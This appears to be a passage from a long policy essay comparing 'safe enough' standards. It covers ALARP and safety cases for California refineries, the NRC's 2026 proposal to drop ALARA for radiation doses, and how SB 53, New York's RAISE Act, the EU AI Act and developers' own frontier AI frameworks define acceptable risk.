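Writing better rules would have taken years. Between 1981 and 2010 OSHA took an average of seven years to issue a major standard, and neither it nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted the changes that the board recommended after earlier fatal accidents. ALARP appealed to the board's staff mainly because it lets an inspector ask for more safety measures as technology improves, under the existing duty and without a new rule.

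The staff proposed that each refinery write a safety case showing how it had reduced the risk of major accidents to ALARP. The regulator would have to accept the safety case before the refinery could operate, and would need enough well-paid engineers to challenge the refinery's claims. Workers would elect safety representatives with a legal role in the process.

### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

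The staff drew heavily on Britain's offshore oil industry. In July 1988 explosions and fire wrecked the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who later helped lead the inquiry into train protection, investigated the disaster and reported in 1990.

Cullen found that the operator, the American company Occidental Petroleum, had no system for examining unlikely but potentially disastrous events. He also criticised the detailed offshore regulations, which left operators little flexibility and discouraged innovation. He wrote that major accidents hardly ever repeat themselves because equipment and people can fail in so many combinations. A rule that would have prevented one accident may therefore do little to prevent others.

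British law already required the most dangerous onshore plants to report to HSE on their safety. Cullen recommended that every offshore installation submit a similar report, called a safety case, and that regulations setting goals replace much of the detailed regulation, with specific rules kept where necessary. The government adopted the safety case requirement in 1992. Australia also adopted it offshore, and extended it to dangerous plants on land after a fire at a gas plant in Longford killed two people in 1998.

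American offshore regulators received similar advice after April 2010, when the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 workers. President Obama's commission on the disaster recommended an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach" in the North Sea. It reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. That makes it hard to blame the companies alone, but the two regions differ in their working cultures, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to safety cases.

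### How the proposal lost its name

More than 150 people attended the meeting in Richmond in January 2014 at which the board was due to vote on the proposal. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wanted to adopt it, but his two colleagues, Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg, outvoted him and gave the staff 120 days to answer questions about it. Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014) quotes Rosenberg telling residents that "what we have now is not working". However, she thought the board had not had time to investigate the disadvantages of safety cases.

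Oil industry groups told the meeting that the existing rules worked and could be improved, and that safety cases would add "complexity and uncertainty". Yet Britain's offshore trade association, whose members include Shell and Exxon, had defended the British system in 2011 as a flexible way of managing risk. Companies may prefer the system they already know.

Labour was divided too. The United Steelworkers, which represented most of California's refinery workers, said "a great deal more work" was needed before a safety case system could be considered for the state. But the union's Local 5 had complained that the industry monitored itself under the existing rules, and a coalition that included the union wanted companies to bear the burden of proving they were safe.

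The dispute spread to the board's investigation of a 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at the Tesoro refinery in Washington state. The draft report on that explosion made the same recommendation. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), Moure-Eraso cancelled a planned vote on the draft, and Griffon and Rosenberg complained that it had "essentially cut and pasted" the Chevron proposal.

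The proposal then lost the support of a federal agency. In March 2014 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace safety, sent OSHA a letter advising it to include safety cases in its standard. In June NIOSH replaced the letter with one that did not mention safety cases. According to the National Law Review's *National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) Withdraws Recommendations* (2014), the second letter had the same date as a White House task force report, which dismissed the idea because nearly all the comments on it were negative.

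Paul Schulte, who signed both letters, told reporters that NIOSH had looked again and found no scientific basis for thinking safety cases more effective than the existing rules. In Safety+Health's *Washington Update*, he declined to say whether industry or political pressure had influenced the change. The lack of evidence is a reasonable objection, but it puts the whole burden of proof on safety cases, and NIOSH did not claim to have evidence that the existing rules worked better.

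In November 2014 the board unanimously approved a weaker version, announced in the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The board asked California to strengthen its existing rules and reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or similar". In May the staff had still wanted the regulator to require improvements to a refinery's report before accepting it, but in the final version the board asked only for a thorough review. It kept the British goal but dropped the power to withhold acceptance, which British regulators use to enforce that goal.

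### What California adopted

California's new refinery rule took effect on 1 October 2017. Refineries must look systematically for corrosion and other damage, and analyse whether their safeguards work. When they correct a hazard, they must first consider the most effective controls, such as removing the hazard altogether. They must also find the root causes of serious incidents and assess risks from fatigue and low staffing.

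| Question | California in 2012 | The board staff's proposal | California since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far must a refinery reduce risk? | It must "control" hazards | To ALARP | As far as feasible |
| Must it analyse whether its safeguards work? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it review possible corrosion damage? | Not specifically | Yes | Yes |
| Must the regulator review its analysis? | No | Yes, and accept it before the refinery operates | No, but the regulator can ask to see it |

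The staff had described "the greatest extent feasible", a phrase in a proposed county ordinance, as very similar to ALARP. The phrase can be much stricter than ALARP, as the Supreme Court showed when it interpreted "feasible" in the cotton dust case. A California court need not interpret a state rule the same way, so it is still unsettled how much weight cost should carry.

The board closed its main recommendation in July 2021, calling California's rule an acceptable alternative. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* acknowledges that the rule does not require the regulator to review hazard analyses or inspect refineries, but says the regulator already has the authority to inspect. That is a weak answer, because Cal/OSHA had that authority before the fire and its inspections missed the problem. A better reason for confidence is the fee the state now charges refineries,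 which was meant to pay for at least 15 new posts in the unit that oversees them.

Refineries must also publish a yearly form with indicators of how well their safety systems are working. In March 2026, the board decided that this requirement satisfied another of its recommendations (Messer 2026, *Board Action Report*).

Federal rules may be moving the other way. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to repeal or amend parts of its chemical accident rule. The board called the proposal "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says*.

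### Would safety cases work in America?

Three years before the board's vote, Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against importing the system. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she wrote that the United States had too few regulators to make it work. At the time, 55 to 60 inspectors covered 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 60 facilities each. A safety case regime would need vastly more inspectors, and she did not expect Congress to pay for them.

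The board's staff largely accepted the premise, writing that without a competent regulator a safety case is "a lifeless document sitting on a shelf". They pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must by law recover at least 90 per cent of its budget from the companies it regulates. Steinzor's objection is strong against a national system but weaker against one for California's 14 refineries, where 15 extra inspectors would make a large difference.

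Steinzor also objects to secrecy. In the North Sea only the company, the regulator and sometimes workers' representatives may see the whole safety case, whereas Americans expect to see and comment on the rules that protect them. The staff replied that American refineries did not have to publish their hazard analyses either. Australia publishes summaries of safety cases, and Britain did so for onshore plants but stopped for security reasons after the attacks of September 2001. These examples show that a safety case regime can be more open than Steinzor feared, but they do not fully answer the objection. American rules let the public see the standard that a company must meet, while under ALARP much of that standard is in the company's own document.

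Steinzor also argues that Britain tolerates levels of risk that conflict with American law. The numbers seem to support this, because Britain's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for workers is a yearly risk, while OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 covers a whole career. But British employers must still reduce risk below the ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable.

Finally, Steinzor cites a British study of offshore maintenance in the North Sea. HSE carried it out between 2004 and 2007, more than a decade after safety cases became compulsory, and found serious neglect of safety-critical equipment. The board's staff credited the system with adapting, because HSE made ageing equipment a priority. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but the written safety cases had not stopped companies from putting off repairs.

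The Center for Progressive Reform, whose president was Steinzor, set out an alternative in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*. It wanted Congress to fund regulators properly, give them more authority and move offshore safety to an agency whose mission was to crack down on offenders.

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to investigate the Deepwater Horizon spill, objects to safety cases themselves because of confirmation bias. Engineers whose job is to argue that a plant is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Leveson would rather have them try to show that the plant is unsafe. She also distrusts safety cases that rely on accident probabilities, because nobody can check estimates for events that have rarely or never happened.

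Chevron's 2009 analysis shows that the first danger is real and that American rules do not prevent it. The team listed reassuring safeguards without asking whether they were working. The board's staff admitted that companies writing safety cases may also try to justify their existing controls instead of looking for better ones.

They answered Leveson by pointing to the role of inspectors. When they visited Britain in March 2014, an HSE inspector of onshore plants told them that he initially rejected almost every safety report he received. HSE said that it inspected each refinery 10 to 15 times a year, and that inspections and discussions with the company mattered more than the report itself. Sceptical inspectors can correct much of a company's bias, but only if the government employs enough of them, so this reply to Leveson works only if Steinzor's first objection can be overcome.

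The staff answered the point about probabilities by saying that HSE also accepts assessments without numbers. The ammonia plant exercise supports Leveson's view of safety cases that do depend on calculation. Richmond was a simpler problem because Chevron knew that this kind of steel corroded, and inspectors could have measured how thin the pipe had become.

### What the accident figures can show

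Leveson told the board that there was "insufficient objective evidence that the safety case is superior". The board's staff had collected several kinds of evidence, but none of them directly tests whether it is.

American refineries had a safety problem. They made up about 1 per cent of the sites in the EPA's accident prevention programme but had 234 recordable accidents between 2000 and 2010, more than any other industry. This record is a reason to change the rules, but it does not show which rules would work better.

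The insurer Swiss Re found that refinery accidents cost three times as much in the United States as in what it called the "EU cluster", and partly blamed a "compliance-driven focus on safety" in America. But the cluster also included Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the other Gulf states and Egypt, so the comparison does not separate countries that require safety cases from countries that do not. The figure came from a 2006 draft and measured financial losses, which depend on the value of the damaged plant as well as on how often accidents happen.

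British offshore operators reported fewer oil and gas leaks after 2000. A 1999 study for HSE had also found fewer accidents since safety cases began, but could not separate the effect of safety cases from that of changes in drilling, oil prices and the industry's own safety programmes. Reporting habits can also change the totals. The trade association told the board's staff that leaks had roughly halved over three years and then started to rise again.

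The evidence from British refineries is even weaker. Serious incidents fell between 2010 and 2012, but dangerous onshore plants had been submitting safety reports since the 1980s, so three years of figures cannot show what difference the reports made. California may eventually provide a better test of its own rule, because its refineries now publish indicators every year.

### ALARP for gas and electricity bills

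In December 2015 another Californian agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, considered ALARP for a different reason. The commission decides how much gas and electricity companies may charge customers, including for safety work, and it had told the companies to base their spending plans on risk. *As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) Risk-informed Decision Framework* (Haine, 2015), a paper by one of the commission's engineers, proposed using ALARP to decide how much safety spending was enough.

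The board's staff wanted ALARP to make refineries do more to reduce risk, while Haine wanted it partly to show when a utility had done enough about one danger and could spend the money on another. British law does not let a company skip a reasonably practicable measure so that it can spend the money on a different danger.

Haine recommended plotting how often a utility's accidents might kill a given number of people. Two sloping lines on the graph separate intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. In his example, an accident that kills at least one person becomes intolerable above a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, and one that kills ten times as many must be ten times rarer. Haine describes the starting values as British, but his limit for an accident that kills 50 people, 1 in 50,000 a year, is ten times stricter than HSE's guideline for a major industrial site.

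The paper proposes a more objective basis for decisions that often rest on "subjective arguments". A graph would make a utility's assumptions easier to examine, but someone would still have to choose where to draw the lines and estimate the frequencies.

The plan still avoids much of what Americans dislike about ALARP. A utility would propose its safety spending in a public case, other parties could dispute the figures, and the commission would decide before the work began. The utility would know what the commission expected before an accident, and would not be the only judge of what its customers' safety was worth. According to the paper's disclaimer, the commission had neither approved nor disapproved it.

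## US radiation rules: the proposal to remove "as low as reasonably achievable"

When the Chemical Safety Board's staff suggested bringing ALARP to California, American nuclear regulators had been enforcing a similar duty for about 40 years. That duty is to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that would remove it.

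### A duty beneath fixed limits

American rules measure doses in rem. One rem is 10 mSv, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. A worker may normally receive up to 5 rem a year and a member of the public up to 100 millirem, about the dose from ten chest X-rays. Anyone the NRC licenses to use radioactive material (a "licensee") must keep within these limits whatever the cost. ALARA then requires licensees to make every reasonable effort to reduce doses further, taking account of cost and available technology. A power plant might add shielding, send in a robot or plan a repair so that workers spend less time near the source.

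The worker limit gives little protection by itself. The NRC puts the chance of a fatal cancer at about 5 in 10,000 per rem, the same figure that British regulators use. A worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would therefore run a 1 in 400 risk from that year's work, two and a half times the British ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Few workers come near the limit, and the NRC attributes this to protective measures that licensees generally base on ALARA.

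### The linear no-threshold model

ALARA makes most sense if every dose carries some risk, as the linear no-threshold model assumes. Each reduction then has some value, and the licensee may stop when further reductions would not be reasonable. If radiation were harmless below a certain dose, reducing doses below that level would not make anyone safer.

Studies of atomic bomb survivors and other groups support the model down to about 10 rem. Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from chance variation. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, the model would predict five extra cancer deaths. But about 2,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and that number could easily vary by 40 through chance alone. Researchers would need to follow roughly 2.5 million people to detect the extra deaths, even if they could rule out differences in smoking and diet.

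Two ongoing studies, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, try to solve this problem by following large groups of radiation workers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that their results so far support a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC itself cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 1 rem.

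The case against the model comes mostly from biology. Cells can repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses, so the risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear model predicts. Nuclear News points out that the NRC says there is evidence of such adaptation but cites no source for it. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, thinks the proposal generally agrees with current science but leaves out key studies that support the linear model.

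Doubts about the linear model are not necessarily a reason to drop ALARA. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* that ALARA needs an estimate of the harm from each dose but would work with any estimate. A regulator who thought the linear model exaggerated the danger could put a lower value on avoiding a small dose, and licensees would then stop spending on dose reduction sooner.

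### The price of a person-rem

The NRC puts a price on each person-rem of radiation avoided. The person-rem measures the combined dose of everyone exposed, so 1,000 people who each receive 1 millirem receive one person-rem between them. The price was $1,000 in 1975, rose to $2,000 in 1995, and is now $5,200 in 2014 dollars.

The NRC calculates the price by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of a fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000, a price of $5,200 corresponds to about $10.4 million for each death prevented. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million would raise the price to $7,100.

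Suppose a $30,000 shield would spare 20 workers 100 millirem each. The NRC values that saving of two person-rem at $10,400, so the shield fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, the spending limit would be $31,200 and the plant would have to install it. ALARA has no such factor, although licensees often act as if it did. The NRC says the amounts they are willing to spend per person-rem vary widely and are generally well above its own figure.

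The NRC treats this extra spending as a sign of excessive caution. But lower doses also save a plant money, because areas with more radiation need tighter access controls and more surveys, which slow work there. Some of the extra spending may therefore make financial sense.

### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

For nuclear safety in general, the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may consider cost when it requires more than adequate protection.

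Under the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it shows that the requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the requirement is necessary for adequate protection or brings the plant into line with existing rules.

The first level resembles the British category of unacceptable risk, where cost hardly matters. The second differs from ALARP in three ways. The regulator has to justify requiring a measure, whereas in Britain the operator has to justify leaving it out. A measure fails if its cost outweighs its benefit, while under ALARP the cost must grossly outweigh the benefit. And a cheap measure with a small benefit can fail because the benefit is not substantial, though ALARP would require it.

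For routine radiation doses, ALARA already requires licensees to look for cheap improvements themselves, so the NRC does not have to justify each one as a new requirement. This makes ALARA unusual in American safety law, and removing it would change what licensees have to do.

The NRC considers the dose limits sufficient for adequate protection, so it says any further reduction under ALARA must be worth its cost. It also says the backfit rule does not apply to its proposal, because licensees could keep their present programmes and would face no new requirements. Restoring ALARA would be harder than removing it, because a future commission would probably have to satisfy the backfit rule for any existing plant that had dropped it.

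### From the 2015 petitions to the 2026 proposal

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model. They relied largely on hormesis, the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. Among other changes, they asked the NRC to drop ALARA, raise the worker limit to 10 rem, and apply the same limit to the public, which would have been 100 times the existing public limit.

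The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for basing regulation on hormesis and said that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported doing so. It also rejected the complaint that ALARA required the lowest possible dose, saying that a licensee complied if it took reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them.

President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which is meant to help quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". It told the NRC to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead.

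Two months later Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, published a report in favour of ending ALARA. The report also recommended a higher radiation limit for the public, which the NRC says was partly meant to make people more willing to accept radiation. The NRC did not adopt that recommendation.

The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026. Joslin and colleagues report that the department adopted no direct replacement and cited "economic and operational burdens" as part of its reason.

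The NRC was more cautious and kept the linear model because it found no alternative that was ready for use and backed by scientific consensus. It also rejected a system that would check only whether doses were below a limit, because science had not established a safe threshold for cancer. Its case against ALARA therefore depends on how people apply the principle rather than on new findings about radiation.

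The NRC still accepts its 2021 description of ALARA, but says that in practice the principle has led to "excessive subjectivity". Licensees cannot tell when they have reduced doses enough, and inspectors may enforce the duty inconsistently. Plants now adopt any method of reducing doses, however small the gain, much as Fingleton says British nuclear companies do.

### What would replace ALARA

The NRC would replace "as low as reasonably achievable" with a "graded approach to dose management", in which a licensee takes specified actions as expected doses rise. For example, an employer must train workers above 100 millirem a year and monitor each worker's dose above 500 millirem. Above 5 rem, it must use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit.

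The first two triggers already exist, and neither requires the employer to reduce anyone's dose. Further guidance would suggest when to add measures such as shielding. An employer could reject a measure that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem if doses stayed within the rules.

For the public, a licensee would not have to analyse projected doses below 25 millirem a year. At or above that level, it could compare the cost of a reduction with its benefit. The proposal would also change several numbers:

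| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly limit | 5 rem, or up to 10 rem in exceptional cases with a lifetime cap | 5 rem, or up to 10 rem if the worker has enough unused dose from the past five years |
| Public's yearly limit | 100 millirem, with exceptions up to 500 | 100 millirem, with exceptions that have no fixed maximum |
| Yearly dose to a neighbour from radioactive releases (effluents) | 10 millirem | 25 millirem, or a higher level below 100 if reductions are not worth their cost |
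| Caregiver of a hospital patient treated with radioactive material | 500 millirem, or more by exemption | 2 rem for each course of treatment |

Under the new worker procedure, someone who had received 1 rem in each of the past four years would have 21 rem unused, because the limit of 5 rem a year allows 25 rem over five years. The employer could let that person receive up to 10 rem this year. Employers have not used the existing procedure since the NRC introduced it in 1991, and the NRC thinks the paperwork deters them. The new version would not require them to check a worker's lifetime dose.

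Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports a graded approach but objects to several details. She thinks individual monitoring should start at 100 millirem instead of 500, and does not see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She partly accepts the complaint about subjectivity, but told Nuclear News that some of the changes may be "just a different type of subjectivity".

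The text of the proposal supports her view. Although a published price and a 25-millirem starting point are clearer than "reasonably achievable", an operator would still estimate the doses and costs being compared, and the guidance would let it propose another method. Exceptions to the public limit would become more open-ended, because the NRC would remove the 500-millirem maximum and judge case by case whether a higher dose was still safe. The NRC also planned to issue the pricing guidance after the rule, so licensees would have to wait to learn some of what the new duty meant.

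Most states license hospitals and other users of radioactive material themselves, under agreements with the NRC. The NRC wants these states' rules on this point to be essentially identical to its own, which would make it hard for them to keep ALARA.

### Would more people be harmed?

*Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying "We're just removing the ambiguity". The nuclear industry's trade association says its members will keep reducing doses. They have a reason to, since radiation makes work slower and more expensive. That incentive is stronger for reducing workers' doses than for reducing releases that reach neighbours, because neighbours' exposure does not slow the work.

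Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, is particularly worried about the higher effluent level. Under the linear model, 70 years at 10 millirem a year would cause about 0.04 fatal cancers per 100 people. At 25 millirem, the figure is 0.09, almost the 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk that OSHA uses as its benchmark for a significant danger to workers. The NRC compares the figure with the 20 in 100 people who will die of cancer anyway, which makes the increase look negligible.

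Actual doses should be much lower, because the calculation assumes a person who lives at the site boundary and receives the largest possible exposure. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied airborne releases from 412 facilities, it found that none gave anyone more than 10 millirem a year and most gave less than 1. That is reassuring about health, but it also suggests that the existing level was not difficult to meet. In Britain, ONR's draft principles would stop inspectors from pressing for further reductions once public doses are down to 0.1 mSv, the same 10 millirem that the NRC now considers "excessively cautious".

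Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, sees merit on both sides. Full protective clothing and a respirator may cause heat stress more dangerous to a worker than the radiation they keep out. But she worries that the worker limit would stay at 5 rem a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2 rem a year, and the NRC declined to follow it partly because actual doses were already lower. If ALARA helped keep doses low, removing it weakens the argument for the higher limit.

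In its announcement, the NRC says ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit" (NRC (2026)). Requiring a measurable benefit is a very demanding test at these doses because, on the linear model's figures, researchers could not detect the benefit of preventing five deaths among 10,000 people.

The NRC expects its proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000. Bahadori calls these savings "quite small" compared with the cost of running the industry, and says they could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses.

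At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, the total saving of about $10.5 million equals the value of avoiding roughly 2,000 person-rem a year. The harm would therefore cancel the savings if the changes gave 100,000 people an extra 20 millirem each per year. Under the linear model, that dose would cause about one cancer death for each year of exposure. The true break-even dose is somewhat lower, because the price is in 2014 dollars.

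Such small savings are hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has seriously held back nuclear power. Nieh says existing reactors will change little, but clearer requirements could help companies design new ones faster. Faster design may be the main benefit, but it is harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork.

### Repairing ALARA instead

Several critics would rather clarify "reasonable" than remove it. Lyman says some people wrongly believe that ALARA requires the lowest possible dose at any cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify the word, though she is open to being persuaded that the graded approach will work as well. The NRC replies that another clarification would not solve the problem for long.

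Joslin and colleagues offer the most detailed alternative. A licensee would first identify the measures whose benefits justify their costs, testing the result with several models of low-dose risk. It would then choose the measure that leaves the lowest dose. They argue that this approach would satisfy a 2024 law requiring the NRC to regulate efficiently, and would be easier to defend in court now that, after *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to agencies on what a law means.

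Suppose one measure costs $1,000 and avoids one person-rem, while another costs $10,000 and avoids two. At $5,200 per person-rem, both are worth their cost. An economist would choose the cheaper one, because avoiding the second person-rem costs another $9,000. Joslin and colleagues would choose the more protective one, as HSE requires when several measures are reasonably practicable. Their version of ALARA would still favour safety, even without a disproportion factor, and would give licensees the price per person-rem that the NRC says they need.

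In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network goes further, calling the changes "deeply flawed" and saying the NRC should start again or abandon them. The network draws on more than 800 former staff and appointees of the Environmental Protection Agency.

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. In July it expected to finish within months, but news coverage up to early December mentions no final rule. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order on 22 October. That rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects, took a little under seven months to complete after it was proposed. At the same pace, the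 radiation rule would be ready in early 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the NRC's licensees must still keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

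## Frontier AI rules: which standard of "safe enough" they set

None of the main American or European rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, sets a numerical limit on risk or uses gross disproportion. Lawmakers worry mainly that such a model could escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a weapon. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can argue about whether a nuclear plant's neighbour should receive 10 or 25 millirem a year because it can measure the dose, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger from frontier models. California and New York require the largest developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it.

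### California and New York: keep to your own plan

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, but neither threshold specifies how safe a model must be.

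*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including recognising a dangerous model and reviewing safeguards before release. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's guideline for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike SB 53, sets a maximum frequency.

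A developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company large enough for the duty to apply. A company can comply by promising little in its framework and keeping to it. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

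The developer also words its own framework, so it can write "should" instead of "shall", as in the industry document on corrosion in the Richmond case.

The legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That is close to a reasonableness test, but it appears only in the findings at the start of the law and creates no duty.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad,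 so New York may later specify more of what a framework must contain. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Two open duties that did not survive

Both states had considered something closer to the British approach. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar companies. That comparison would have worked rather like the use of relevant good practice in ALARP. The court could also have weighed cost, as in ordinary negligence, and the Attorney General would have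 had to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not their use was dangerous, so little can be inferred from the veto about the reasonable care standard.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul complained that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed it only after legislators agreed to changes. The amended Act has no such bar. An American employer might make the same objection to ALARP, that it doesn't give fair notice of what the law requires.

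### The companies' own frameworks

The state laws enforce whatever framework a developer has written, so the working standard is in those frameworks, which the companies revise often. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described dangerous capabilities, listed safeguards for a model that reached them, and left the final decision to the company's own leaders or committees.

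Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless its safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI asked whether safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind required an internal body to approve a safety case before general release. None of them set a probability or said how much a company should spend to make a small risk smaller.

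All three also allowed for competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

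A British dutyholder could not use a rival's low standards to justify its own. But a safeguard against misuse prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, so ALARP would require less spending on that safeguard. This argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's escaped model does not make a developer's own model any less dangerous.

SB 53 excludes dangers from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion for a misuse risk just because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

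### Europe: "technically feasible" and "acceptable"

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce risk from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers a frontier model only when somebody builds the model into such a system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

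This resembles the tolerability of risk framework, but the Act gives no figure for its ceiling and leaves the first judgement to providers. They must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose in advance.

The Commission's draft AI Act required risks to be reduced "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, objected that this standard was exacting and left no room for cost. They supported amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. Legislators changed the phrase to "technically feasible", which still does not mention cost. Read literally, it is stricter than the American cotton dust test, which required OSHA to consider whether the industry could afford the limit.

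Other parts of the article soften it. The duty covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and the measures should achieve "an appropriate balance". A court could interpret either phrase as allowing cost to be considered. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* goes further and links "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP, but the Act does not contain the British test.

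Providers must be able to show the authorities that they comply, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain. This is theoretical for now because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models. The European Commission describes the accompanying *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), concerns "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

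Under Commitment 4, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each company that signs agrees to specify its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, determine whether its model meets them, and decide whether to proceed. If the risk is acceptable on those criteria, the company has satisfied Commitment 4. Under ALARP, it would still have to adopt a cheap measure that made the model safer.

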